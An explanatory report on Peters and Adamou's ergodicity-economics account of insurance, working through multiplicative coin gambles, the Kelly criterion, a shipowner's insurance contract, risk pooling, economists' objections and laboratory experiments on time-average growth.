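# Peters and Adamou's result that insurance makes wealth grow faster

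## Why insurance is a puzzle, and two ways of averaging a gamble

An insurance contract moves a risk from one party to another for a fee. To avoid losing money, the insurer must charge more than it expects to pay out, so the average customer gets back less than he pays in. In 2014 Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate who had helped build the standard theory of markets, asked why such contracts exist at all. Ole Peters and Alexander Adamou of the London Mathematical Laboratory took up the question in *Insurance makes wealth grow faster* (2017). They argue that a contract can lower the buyer's wealth on average and still make the wealth of both buyer and insurer grow faster over the long run.

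Arrow raised the question at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems. According to Peters and Adamou, he listed it among the weaknesses of general equilibrium theory, which models an economy where prices balance supply and demand in every market at once. He said the existing answers were not good enough, because financial derivatives are a form of insurance and make up the largest market on earth. In *Kenneth Arrow and nonequilibrium economics*, the economist Brian Arthur (2018) remembers Arrow's talk at the institute on 6 November 2014 as a long, point-by-point list of places where the theory fails to match real economies. Arthur does not mention insurance, so the claim that Arrow raised the question rests on Peters and Adamou's report.

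Suppose a homeowner faces a 1% chance of a $100,000 fire. The expected value of the loss (the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability) is $1,000. A fee of exactly that size is called the net premium. An insurer that charges only the net premium makes nothing on average. If it charges $1,200 instead, the contract lowers the homeowner's expected wealth by $200 and raises the insurer's by the same amount. In general, for a loss L with probability p and a fee F, signing changes the buyer's expected wealth by pL − F and the insurer's by F − pL. No fee makes both changes positive, so if people cared only about expected wealth, nobody would sign.

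Economists usually reply that the buyer is risk averse. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between gambles with the same expected value in money, but most people will give up some expected money to avoid the risk of a large loss. Other replies are that the two sides have unequal information, so that each believes the contract favours him, or that one of them is irrational. Arrow was unhappy with the common answers, according to *Insurance as an ergodicity problem* (Peters, 2023). "Risk aversion" is either another name for the fact that one party accepts a poor deal, or a description of a buyer who keeps choosing badly. Derivatives traders are professionals who deal with each other repeatedly, so it is hard to believe that one side keeps fooling the other.

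Peters and Adamou attribute the puzzle to expected value itself. Their argument depends on the difference between two kinds of average, which is easier to see with a coin toss than with a house fire.

### One coin, two averages

A gambler starts with $100 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, tails multiplies it by 0.6, and whatever is left carries into the next toss. Peters has used this gamble in talks and papers for years, and *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) works through it in detail.

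Suppose a huge crowd plays, each person with a separate coin. After one toss, about half of them have $150 and half have $60, so the mean is $105. The mean grows by another 5% with every toss, so after 100 tosses it is 1.05 to the power of 100, or about 131, times the starting wealth. This mean is the expected value, and by that measure the game is very good.

Over a long run, a single player throws about as many heads as tails. Each pair of one head and one tail, in either order, multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10%. That is a loss of about 5% per toss, since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95. If she throws exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, she ends with about 0.005 times her starting wealth, or 52 cents. This is also the median result, the one in the middle when all the players are ranked by wealth.

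The time-average growth rate is the rate at which one person's wealth grows when she repeats a gamble for a very long time. It equals the average change in the logarithm of her wealth per toss. A head adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the logarithm and a tail subtracts 0.511, so the average is −0.053 a toss. By the law of large numbers, her actual average converges to this figure with probability one as the number of tosses grows, so her wealth approaches zero.

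A very small share of players hold most of the money that keeps the mean going up. A player needs at least 56 heads in 100 tosses to come out ahead, and about 14% of players manage it. Beating the mean takes at least 62 heads, which about 1% manage. More than half of the mean comes from players who throw 71 heads or more. About one player in 62,000 does this, and each ends up with over a million times what they began with.

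Jason Collins simulated 10,000 players for a blog post, each starting with $100. After 100 tosses, their mean wealth was $16,697, but their median wealth was 52 cents, and 86% of them had less than they started with. One player, who had thrown exactly 71 heads, had $117 million, or 70% of the total. Without this player, the mean was about $5,000. Only about one in seven groups of 10,000 would include anyone that lucky, so the simulation's high mean was partly luck. Collins then extended the game to 1,000 tosses. The expected wealth per player at that point is more than 10²³ dollars, but the actual mean was $24, and a single player held 98.5% of the total.

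### What "ergodic" means, and why it depends on the dynamics

A quantity is ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value. The term comes from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann introduced the idea in the 1870s. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, because the crowd's mean wealth rises by 5% a toss while each player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss in the long run.

It matters that the gains and losses compound. Under multiplicative dynamics, they are fixed proportions of current wealth, as with the coin above. Under additive dynamics, they are fixed sums, so heads might pay $50 and tails cost $40 whatever your current wealth. If you start with $100, a head and a tail then leave you with $110, compared with $90 under multiplicative dynamics. Over a long additive game, you gain an average of $5 a toss, which is the expected value.

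Wealth itself drifts up or down in both versions, so it is never ergodic. Peters and Gell-Mann instead look for an ergodic measure of the *change* in wealth. This is the change in dollars under additive dynamics and the change in the logarithm of wealth under multiplicative dynamics. They consider multiplicative dynamics more realistic in most cases, because additive dynamics give a millionaire and a pauper the same chance of becoming $10,000 richer. For very small stakes, they accept the additive version as a fair approximation.

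Under multiplicative dynamics, swings also reduce wealth over time even when the expected change is zero. Someone who gains 10% and then loses 10% ends up with 99% of what he started with, and if the gain and loss are each 50%, he ends up with 75%. A person whose wealth compounds therefore has a reason to pay for insurance that makes the swings smaller, even if they don't make him nervous.

### Bernoulli's logarithm

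People have doubted that expected wealth is a good guide to behaviour for nearly as long as the idea has existed. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published the most influential alternative in 1738. His *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954, in English translation) imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thinks the man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. This trade in risk suits both men, who differ only in how much they own.

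Bernoulli's explanation was that people weigh the usefulness of money, its utility, rather than the amount. He assumed that a small gain dx adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth x a person already has, or b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Total utility is then b times the logarithm of x, plus a constant, so the same percentage change in wealth changes utility by the same amount at any level of wealth. Someone with this utility function and $100 turns the coin toss down, because the average of ln 150 and ln 60 is ln 94.87, which makes the gamble worth only as much to them as a sure $94.87.

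Expected utility theory generalises the idea. A rational agent maximises the expected value of a utility function over outcomes, and that function need not be logarithmic. Bernoulli allowed exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs exactly 2,000 more to buy his freedom. He also applied his rule to marine insurance, and concluded that it "offers advantages to all persons concerned".

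### Kelly's stake

The logarithm turned up again, for a different reason, in John Kelly's work on noisy communication lines at Bell Labs. His paper *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) considers a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable private wire and can bet on them at even money. Each tip is right with probability q. Betting everything every time maximizes his expected capital, but he will eventually go broke with probability one. If he instead stakes a fraction f of his capital each time, his long-run growth rate is q·log(1 + f) + (1 − q)·log(1 − f), which is highest when f = 2q − 1. With tips that are right 60% of the time, he should stake 20%.

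Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler stakes the share of his wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility recommends the same stake, but Kelly was explicit that his reason had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He used logarithms because they add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Kelly wrote that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but forbade him to reinvest his winnings, he should maximise expected value instead. In this report's terms, his wealth would then follow additive dynamics. Kelly also conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the case for staking everything depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

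A more general version of the formula covers bets like the coin. If each dollar staked gains u dollars with probability q and loses d dollars otherwise, the best share of one's wealth to stake is q/d − (1 − q)/u. For the coin, that is 0.5/0.4 − 0.5/0.5, or a quarter.

| Share of wealth staked | Heads multiplies wealth by | Tails multiplies wealth by | Growth of the mean, per toss | Time-average growth, per toss |
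|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.125 | 0.90 | +1.25% | +0.6% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.80 | +2.5% | 0 |
| 75% | 1.375 | 0.70 | +3.75% | −1.9% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0.60 | +5% | −5.1% |

The mean keeps rising as the stake goes up. The time-average growth rate peaks when the player stakes a quarter of their wealth, falls to zero at a half, and keeps falling after that. (Some versions of the formula give the best bet as 10%, because they define the bet as only the money lost on tails.) When Collins reran his simulation with the quarter stake, 95% of players were ahead after 1,000 tosses, and the median player had turned $100 into almost $50,000.

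### What ergodicity economics proposes

Peters trained in statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of randomly moving particles, and began applying its methods to economics around 2006, according to the Santa Fe Institute, where he is a professor. He founded the London Mathematical Laboratory. Adamou, a former director of the laboratory, has since moved to VesselsValue, a shipping-data company, according to Econ Journal Watch's *Alexander Adamou* page. The two published a textbook on their approach in June 2025.

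Ergodicity economics is a research programme that models people as maximising the time-average growth rate of their wealth. Researchers first ask how a person's wealth changes over time, then work out which measure of growth is ergodic under those dynamics. If wealth compounds, that measure uses the logarithm of wealth. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* site presents this as one possible account of where utility functions come from, which expected utility theory leaves open. On this view, the logarithm describes a person's circumstances, whereas Bernoulli took it to describe how much benefit a person gets from money. Economists dispute whether ergodicity economics is a rival to expected utility theory or a special case of it.

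Peters and Adamou also explain why insurance looks pointless when people judge it by expected value. They point out that taking an expected value is mathematically the same as having a large group pool all its wealth after each gamble and share it equally. Everyone in such a group already has perfect insurance at the net premium, so a real contract at a higher fee can only look worse.

Pooling can turn the coin's losses into gains. One player alone loses about 5% a toss. If two players toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after every round, each loses only about 0.2% a toss. With three players, each gains about 1.6%. Each player's expected wealth is the same in all three cases. An insurance contract shares risk less completely and involves a fee, so whether both sides' wealth grows faster depends on the fee and on how much each side owns. Peters and Adamou work this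 out for a merchant's ship, an example they took from Bernoulli.

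## The shipping contract worked through

Peters and Adamou posted the first version of their insurance paper in July 2015, eight months after Arrow's talk, and revised it in July 2017. In their example, a shipowner with $100,000 sends a ship out from Amsterdam every month. If it comes back, he gains $4,000. There is a 5% chance that it sinks, in which case he gains nothing and has to spend $30,000 on a new ship. An insurer with $1,000,000 offers to cover him for $1,800 a month. If the ship sinks, the insurer pays him $34,000, which covers the new ship and the lost gain. With insurance, the owner ends the first month with $102,200 whether or not the ship sinks.

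By expected value, the owner should refuse the insurance. Without it he expects to gain 0.95 × $4,000 − 0.05 × $30,000 = $2,300 a month, and with it he gets $2,200. The net premium is 5% of $34,000, or $1,700, so the insurer expects to keep $100 of each month's fee, which is the $100 the owner gives up.

### Growth rates for both sides

Suppose the owner repeats the voyage for a very long time, and the gain and the loss stay the same share of his wealth. A good month multiplies his wealth by 1.04 and a bad month multiplies it by 0.70. In the long run 95% of months are good, so the logarithm of his wealth rises by an average of 0.95 × ln 1.04 + 0.05 × ln 0.70 = 0.0194 a month, or 1.94%.

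Write W for the owner's wealth, V for the insurer's, G for the gain, C for the cost of a new ship, p for the chance of losing it, L for the payout and F for the fee. The monthly growth rates are then:

- Owner without insurance: (1 − p)·ln(1 + G/W) + p·ln(1 − C/W)
- Owner with insurance: ln(1 + (G − F)/W)
- Insurer with the contract: (1 − p)·ln(1 + F/V) + p·ln(1 + (F − L)/V)

Without the contract, the insurer does no business and its wealth doesn't grow. The table shows the results of both ways of judging the deal, recalculated from the paper's inputs.

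| | Expected change in wealth, per month | Time-average growth rate, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Owner without insurance | +$2,300 | 1.94% |
| Owner with insurance | +$2,200 | 2.18% |
| Effect of the contract on the owner | −$100 | +0.23 percentage points |
| Effect of the contract on the insurer | +$100 | +0.0072 percentage points |

The paper gives 0.24 for the owner and 0.0071 for the insurer. The differences are small and don't affect the result that both sides' wealth grows faster with the contract than without it.

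The insured owner's advantage may take a long time to show. Over ten years an uninsured owner loses six ships on average. If he loses exactly six, he ends up with $1.03 million, against $1.36 million for an insured owner. But there is a 44% chance that he loses five or fewer, in which case he finishes ahead of the insured owner. The growth rate describes what happens in the long-run limit, and in this example it would take roughly 300 years for the insured owner to be 95% sure of being ahead. These figures are this report's own calculations.

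### Which fees suit both

The owner gains from insurance if the fee leaves him with more than his certainty equivalent, the sure amount that he values as highly as the gamble. Under multiplicative dynamics, the logarithm of this amount equals the expected logarithm of his wealth after the voyage. His certainty equivalent is therefore 104,000^0.95 × 70,000^0.05, or $101,962. With insurance he has $104,000 minus the fee, so the most he should pay is $2,038.

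The lowest fee the insurer should accept has no neat formula, but setting the insurer's growth rate to zero and solving numerically gives $1,728. Any fee between $1,728 and $2,038 makes both sides' wealth grow faster (the two limits are calculated here; the paper shows the range as a graph). The net premium of $1,700, which economists often call the fair price, is below this range. If an insurer with $1,000,000 charged $1,700, its wealth would shrink by 0.0028% a month in the long run.

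The owner's limit rises steeply when the possible loss is close to everything he has. In a later blog post, Peters considers a buyer who faces a possible loss with no offsetting gain. The highest fee this buyer should accept is W × [1 − (1 − L/W)^p]. If the loss would take all his wealth, this limit equals his entire wealth, however unlikely the loss is. Peters accepts that such a person is "in a sense well advised" to pay. But the limit is this extreme only when the loss is total. A buyer should pay up to 4.5% of his wealth to avoid a 1% chance of losing 99% of it, and up to 8.8% to avoid a 1% chance of losing 99.99% (calculated here).

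### Very large insurers, and reckless ones

Economists often assume that insurance companies are risk neutral. Peters and Adamou's formula shows why this is usually a good approximation. When x is small, ln(1 + x) is close to x, so for an insurer whose wealth V is much larger than the fee and the payout, the growth rate is close to (F − pL)/V, the expected profit as a share of wealth. Such an insurer will accept almost any fee above the net premium.

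The next term in the approximation gives the markup the insurer needs over the net premium, about p(1 − p)L²/2V. This is the variance of the payout divided by twice the insurer's wealth. The markup is about $28 for an insurer with $1 million, less than $3 with $10 million, and 3 cents with $1 billion (worked here). The owner and the insurer can therefore follow the same rule, even though the owner looks cautious and the insurer seems indifferent to risk.

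The approximation fails when the payout is large compared with the insurer's wealth. Peters and Adamou criticise a 1976 model by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz in which insurers care only about expected profit, and so would accept a contract that could bankrupt them. Suppose an insurer with $30,000 takes on the owner's ship for $1,800. Its expected profit is still $100, but if the ship sinks in the first month, it owes $2,200 more than it has (this report's calculation). Its growth rate from such a contract is minus infinity, because no later gain can restore wealth that has reached zero. Peters and Adamou add that actual insurers instead decide how large a chance of bankruptcy they can tolerate over a given period, and look for profit within that limit.

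### How rich the insurer has to be

The insurer in the example is ten times as rich as the owner, and the example would not work without some difference in wealth. Suppose instead that the insurer has $101,962, the owner's certainty equivalent, and charges $2,038, the highest fee the owner would accept. If the ship comes back, the insurer has $104,000. If it sinks, he pays out $34,000 and has $70,000. The owner faced these same two outcomes, with the same probabilities, before he bought insurance. That gamble is worth $101,962 to anyone who follows this rule, so the insurer neither gains nor loses by signing.

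A richer insurer would accept a lower fee, which leaves room for a deal. But an insurer with $100,000, for example, would need at least $2,047, which is more than the owner is willing to pay (calculated for this report).

Bernoulli used the same shortcut in 1738. His merchant, Caius, has bought goods that will sell for 10,000 rubles in St Petersburg if they get there, and five ships in a hundred sink on the way. Insurance costs 800 rubles. Bernoulli calculates that Caius should buy it if the rest of his fortune is less than 5,043 rubles, and that the insurer should have at least 14,243. He notes that the insurer's figure needs no further calculation, because it is Caius's figure plus 9,200, the value of the cargo minus the fee. If the fee falls to 600 rubles, Caius should insure unless the rest of his fortune is more than 20,478, but the insurer needs 29,878.

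People with equal wealth can still insure each other in some cases. The owner's certainty equivalent is above his present wealth only because his voyage is profitable on average. A person who faces a pure loss has a certainty equivalent below his present wealth, so a neighbour with the same wealth, or even a little less, can afford to insure him.

Peters relies on this for the simulation in his 2023 editorial for the *Annals of Actuarial Science*. Five agents repeatedly face a 5% chance of losing 95% of their wealth. Whoever faces the risk asks the other four for a price, and each quotes the fee that would leave its own growth rate unchanged. The agent accepts the lowest quote if that raises its own growth rate. Five other agents face the same risks but care only about expected wealth, so they never buy insurance. In the long run, the first group outperforms the second exponentially. By our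 calculation, for two agents with equal wealth, fees between 10.4% and 13.9% of that wealth raise both agents' growth rates, compared with a net premium of 4.75%.

In these simulations, richer agents tend to insure poorer ones because a given loss disrupts them less, and the richest agent can keep its lead for a long time. But the condition on wealth also limits that lead. Once the richest agent has much more than the others, none of them can afford to insure it, and a single uninsured loss can bring its wealth back to their level.

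In *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024) placed 4,096 agents on a grid and allowed each to trade only with its four nearest neighbours. Insurance still benefited everyone, though lasting rich and poor neighbourhoods formed. Their main simulation insures an odd risk: an even chance of gaining 140% or losing 60% of one's wealth. The expected gain is 40%, but an agent that takes the bet repeatedly loses about 2% a round in the long run. An agent should therefore pay up to 2% of its wealth to avoid the bet, and an equally rich neighbour should take it on for as little as 1.4%. If the neighbour instead took half the bet for no fee, both agents' wealth would grow by about 9% a round, by this report's calculation. A contract that transfers the whole risk can therefore benefit both agents, but much less than sharing the risk would.

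### Two equal owners who pool

Sharing also solves the problem of the insurer with $100,000. Suppose this person is a second shipowner with a separate ship and the same prospects. The two can pool their wealth after every voyage and split it equally, like the players with two coins. Swapping risks would change nothing, since each would still depend on one ship.

Both ships come back in 90.25% of months, and each owner gains 4%. In 9.5% of months one ship sinks, and each owner loses 13%. Both ships sink in only 0.25% of months, and each owner loses 30%. Each owner's wealth grows at 2.13% a month, up from 1.94% without the contract, while the expected gain is still $2,300. If a third owner joins, the rate rises to 2.18% (calculated for this report), about the same as with the $1,800 policy, and the owners don't need a rich insurer.

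Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, worked out this effect for living things that share food or other resources. They revised the paper for a journal as *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle* (Peters and Adamou, 2022). In their model, resources grow at an average rate μ, with random fluctuations of size σ. The time-average growth rate is μ − σ²/2 for someone who grows alone. If N partners continually pool and share their resources, each grows at μ − σ²/(2N), because their independent fluctuations partly cancel out. In their simulation, μ is 0.15 and σ² is 0.2, so the growth rate per unit of time is 0.05 for someone alone and 0.10 for each member of a pair. Adding more partners brings the rate closer to 0.15 but never above it.

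A grower can benefit from sharing even with a weaker partner. If the second grower fluctuates as much as the first but has a μ of only 0.06, it would shrink at a rate of 0.04 alone. Together they grow at 0.055, slightly faster than the stronger one would alone (calculated here).

The model assumes that pooling costs nothing and that nobody can leave. When only one ship sinks, though, the luckier owner has to give the other $17,000, and at that moment he would be richer if he broke the agreement. An insurer collects the fee before anyone knows what has happened to the ship, but the owner still has to trust the insurer to pay. Pooling also helps only if the fluctuations are at least partly independent. If the two ships always sailed together and sank in the same storms, the owners would gain nothing by pooling.

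### When the stakes don't grow with wealth

The result depends on multiplicative dynamics. Under additive dynamics, the contract costs the owner $100 a month and earns the insurer the same amount, both on average and in the long run, so it is zero-sum again. Peters and Gell-Mann hold that a person can choose which gambles to take but not how wealth carries over from one gamble to the next.

Peters argues in the editorial that real wealth is at least partly multiplicative. Savings earn interest, and money spent on a safe home, an education or a car to get to work can raise later income. Likewise, a person who loses a house to a fire may lose more than its price. Wand and colleagues are more guarded, conceding that the multiplicative structure of their own model is not entirely realistic.

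The growth formula assumes that every later voyage puts the same share of the shipowner's wealth at stake. When he has $200,000, for example, the gain must be $8,000, a new ship must cost $60,000 and the fee must be $3,600. If he keeps the same $30,000 ship and pays the same $1,800 fee, the contract becomes less useful to him as he gets richer. By the method Bernoulli used for Caius, the shipowner should stop insuring once he has about $293,000 (calculated for this report).

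As his wealth grows, he might also buy more ships, as a successful shipowner probably would. With $200,000 and two independent ships, he has the same growth rate as the two owners who pooled. With $300,000 and three ships, his wealth grows very slightly faster without insurance than if he insured all three at $1,800 each (this report's calculation).

Bernoulli also recommended dividing goods among several ships. His second merchant, Sempronius, has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if they travel on one ship and 7,033 if they are divided between two. Using more ships raises the value further, but never above the expected value of 7,200.

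### The same sum as expected logarithmic utility

The owner's growth rate is the expected logarithm of his wealth at the end of the month minus the logarithm of his wealth at the start. This is also the expected change in utility for someone with logarithmic utility, so the two calculations are identical term by term and give the same acceptable fees. Peters and Adamou point this out. The equivalence is why Bernoulli could find a fee that suited both parties in his example without mentioning repeated voyages.

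Peters and Adamou maintain that the two explanations differ even though the arithmetic is the same. The difference matters when a prediction fails. If someone turns down a contract that would raise his expected logarithmic utility, an economist can conclude that he has some other utility function and look no further. Under Peters and Adamou's approach, researchers can test whether his wealth grows multiplicatively and ask whether he is making a mistake.

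The existence of insurance can't settle the matter, because many other utility functions also produce a deal. Peters and Adamou try the square root of wealth, which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728. With the same ship and $1,800 fee, the contract raises expected utility for both the owner and the insurer. By this report's calculation, any fee from $1,714 to $1,859 suits both, a narrower range than with the logarithm. A buyer who pays $1,800 could be following either rule. Someone who agrees to pay $1,950 is not using the square root, but that doesn't show whether he has logarithmic utility or wants his wealth to grow.

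Square-root behaviour does not count against ergodicity economics as a whole either. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) prove that a very broad class of utility functions can each be matched to some form of wealth dynamics. The function has to be invertible, and its inverse has to be twice differentiable. Under the matching dynamics, a person who maximises expected utility also maximises the time-average growth rate. For the square root, the matching dynamics have fluctuations that grow with wealth, but more slowly than wealth itself. Any single purchase of insurance that fits one of these utility functions therefore also fits growth maximisation under some dynamics. To test the theory, researchers have to know or control the wealth dynamics and see whether people's choices change when the dynamics do.

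## Economists' objections and the experiments that test the theory

Most published criticism of ergodicity economics concerns its claims against expected utility theory. In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, Peters accused that theory and its descendants of "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, replied that expected utility theory makes no such assumption. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and it can apply to a choice that one person makes only once. Expected utility is only a number used to rank the options, so nobody has to receive it as an average, either over time or across a group of people.

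The insurance puzzle arises only for people who are risk neutral in money. Expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to be risk neutral, so Peters and Adamou's result shows that judging insurance by expected money is a mistake, but it doesn't show a mistake in the theory. Arrow's separate complaint, that "risk aversion" merely names the buyer's behaviour, is about where the utility function comes from.

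Doctor and colleagues also think growth is a poor guide to choice. They imagine a person with $10,000 who must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves her with a thousandth of a cent. Process B usually multiplies her wealth by 10, but each round there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it multiplies her wealth by 10 to the power of −200,000 instead. B gives her a more than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million, and almost everyone would choose it. Under the growth rule, she should choose A, because the rare loss is so large that it makes the average change in the logarithm of her wealth lower under B.

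Logarithmic utility also picks A, so the example counts equally against it and the growth rule. The example also relies on treating a sum like 10 to the power of −200,000 dollars as vastly worse than a cent. If wealth could not fall below one cent, the logarithm would favour B (calculated here). But the growth rule has the same weakness when applied to insurance for a buyer who could lose everything.

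Their other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that people don't just try to be as rich as possible at the end of their lives. They spend along the way, need more money while they raise children, and want to avoid temporary falls in income. A single growth rate captures none of this. Peters responded in the same volume of the journal with *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), and has since argued that expected utility theory fails by its own standard.

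### Do expected-utility maximisers end up with less utility?

Peters and Hulme, in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, begin with a risk-neutral person who repeatedly stakes everything on the coin from the first section. Her expected utility rises with every toss, but her actual utility is certain to fall in the long run. They then extend the argument to any utility function. More wealth always means more utility, so a person who maximises the growth of wealth must eventually have more utility than one who maximises anything else.

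Their worked example is an investor who can borrow free of charge and has to decide how much to put into a risky asset. The asset has an average return μ and volatility σ. If she invests l times her wealth, her long-run growth rate is lμ − l²σ²/2, which is highest when l = μ/σ². They compare this with investors who have isoelastic utility, a family of functions with a single risk aversion parameter, η:

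u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), or ln x when η = 1.

An η of 0 means risk neutrality, 0.5 gives the square root, and higher values mean more caution. An investor who maximises the expected value of this function chooses l = μ/(ησ²), which equals the growth-optimal choice only when η is 1.

In their simulation, μ is 0.05 and σ is 0.2. If these are yearly figures, the growth maximiser invests 1.25 times her wealth, and her wealth grows at 3.1% a year in the long run. An investor with square-root utility invests 2.5 times her wealth, and her long-run growth rate is zero. After a century, the median growth maximiser has 23 times her starting wealth, while the median square-root investor has what she started with.

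The mathematics is right, but maximising expected utility was never meant to guarantee the highest actual utility. No rule can, because the result depends on luck. After the same century, the square-root investor's *expected* square root of wealth is more than twice the growth maximiser's. She also has an 11% chance of being the richer of the two, and that chance would take about 170 years to fall to 5% (all calculated here). She accepts that she will probably fall behind in return for a small chance of a very large fortune, which may be unwise but is consistent with what she wants. Peters and Hulme acknowledge that the expected-utility investor can finish ahead in any finite simulation.

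They also overstate how much damage expected utility theory does. They write that investors lose their wealth exponentially fast unless l is in a "small range", from 0 to 2μ/σ². Every investor with an η above 0.5 has an l in that range. An investor with an η of 2, for example, still grows her wealth at 2.3% a year.

### How much of the theory is new

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification". They argue that its proponents misunderstand how utility theories work, and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology.

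Economists had already argued at length about maximising growth. In *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022), an attempt to state the axioms behind ergodicity economics, Joshua Lawson recounts how many supporters of the Kelly criterion claimed that logarithmic utility was the only rational kind, and how Paul Samuelson attacked them for it in the 1960s and 1970s. The idea that the right rule depends on the dynamics isn't entirely new either, since Kelly had recommended maximising expected value to a gambler who can't reinvest his winnings. Lawson credits Peters and his colleagues with a new observation. Researchers had found growth-optimal versions of several utility functions, including the square root, but nobody had pointed out that each one turns a particular kind of wealth dynamics into something ergodic.

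Eleven researchers, including Peters, Adamou and Hulme, answered Ford and Kay in the same issue of *Econ Journal Watch*. Their *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) took the main criticism to be that the theory works only in the infinite long run, when no uncertainty is left. They argued that uncertainty is large in the situations their model covers, and pointed to laboratory experiments in which its predictions differ from those of expected utility theory. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay (2024) said that the reply misread their paper and left their criticism unanswered. The experiments bear on whether the theory describes how people make decisions, though they can't settle who had the idea first.

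### A bet on which the two theories disagree

Critics also argue that ergodicity economics makes no falsifiable predictions. This criticism has some merit outside the laboratory, where a researcher who doesn't know the wealth dynamics can explain almost any choice afterwards.

When the dynamics are known, that freedom disappears. Lawson starts from four axioms that come close to ordinary expected utility theory and leave the utility function open. A fifth axiom says that people rank wealth processes by their long-run growth, and the dynamics then determine the function. (Lawson gives only a sketch of the main proof.)

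Suppose someone with $30 can bet on a fair coin that pays $15 on heads and costs $11 on tails. One toss leaves her with $45 or $19. If she has logarithmic utility, she values taking the bet the same as having the square root of 45 × 19, or $29.24, for certain. That is less than the $30 she already has, so she refuses. She would accept the same bet if she had more than $41.25.

Under the growth rule, whether she should accept the first toss depends on the tosses that follow. If every later toss also pays $15 or costs $11, the dynamics are additive, she gains an average of $2 a toss, and she should accept. If the stakes instead stay in proportion to her wealth, at plus 50% or minus 37%, she would lose about 2.5% a toss in the long run, and she should refuse. The first toss is identical in both cases, so a fixed utility function applied to that toss alone gives the same answer in both.

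Accepting may still be unwise. Three tails in a row would cost her $33, and she has only $30. If she has to stop when her money runs out, her chance of eventually going broke is between 38% and 49% (calculated here). The average gain of $2 a toss describes her future only if she can go into debt and keep playing on the same terms.

### Three experiments

The growth rule predicts that η is 0 under additive dynamics and 1 under multiplicative dynamics, whereas a fixed isoelastic utility function predicts that each person has the same η under both. Most studies of risk-taking can't test these predictions against each other, because they use one-off lotteries and leave the dynamics undefined. In one earlier game, run by Haghani and Dewey, players could bet part of their money in each of many multiplicative rounds. They bet about 15% on average, when 20% would have maximised growth. But Haghani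 and Dewey didn't vary the dynamics, so their results can't show whether the players were adapting to them.

Three studies use both kinds of dynamics: *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021), *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) and *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026).

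| Study | Participants analysed | Choices per person | Pay that depended on the choices | η, additive | η, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meder and colleagues | 18 | 624 | Up to 2,000 Danish kroner a day | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Vanhoyweghen and colleagues | 81 | 80 | Six prizes for the highest final capital | No estimate | No estimate |
| Skjold and colleagues | 58 | 320 | Up to 5,000 kroner | 0.10 | 1.06 |

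In a 2021 Copenhagen study, Meder and colleagues tested people in a brain scanner on two days, one with additive changes to their wealth and one with multiplicative changes. Participants began each day with 1,000 kroner, about $155. They first watched nine abstract images, each of which had a fixed effect on their wealth. On the additive day an image could add or subtract up to 428 kroner, and on the multiplicative day the effects ranged from roughly halving their wealth to roughly doubling it. Participants then chose between pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair had a 50% chance of being the outcome. They didn't see the outcomes, and at the end of the day the computer applied ten of them at random.

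Estimated risk aversion rose in all 18 participants, by an average of 1.001, almost exactly the predicted amount. The researchers also compared a growth-maximising model with a fixed isoelastic function and a version of prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. There was a 97.6% probability that the growth model described more people than either alternative.

A simpler test supported the theory less clearly. It used the 25 of each day's 312 choices in which maximizing linear utility and maximizing logarithmic utility lead to different gambles. On the multiplicative day, participants chose the logarithmic option 72% of the time. The theory predicts that they would choose the linear option more often on the additive day, but they still chose the logarithmic one 49% of the time.

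Doctor and colleagues, who had read an early version of the study, objected that participants received only a final payout, so an economist should apply expected utility to that payout and not to each choice. Participants couldn't work out the chances of different payouts, and multiplied gains are harder to judge than added ones, so people who dislike unknown odds might have played more safely on the multiplicative day for that reason alone.

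The limit on winnings is another possible explanation. Repeated multiplication produces some very large fortunes, but participants couldn't collect more than 2,000 kroner. A participant who knew about the limit and cared only about expected pay would therefore have had a reason to be more cautious on the multiplicative day. Without a limit, the same participant should be risk neutral on both days.

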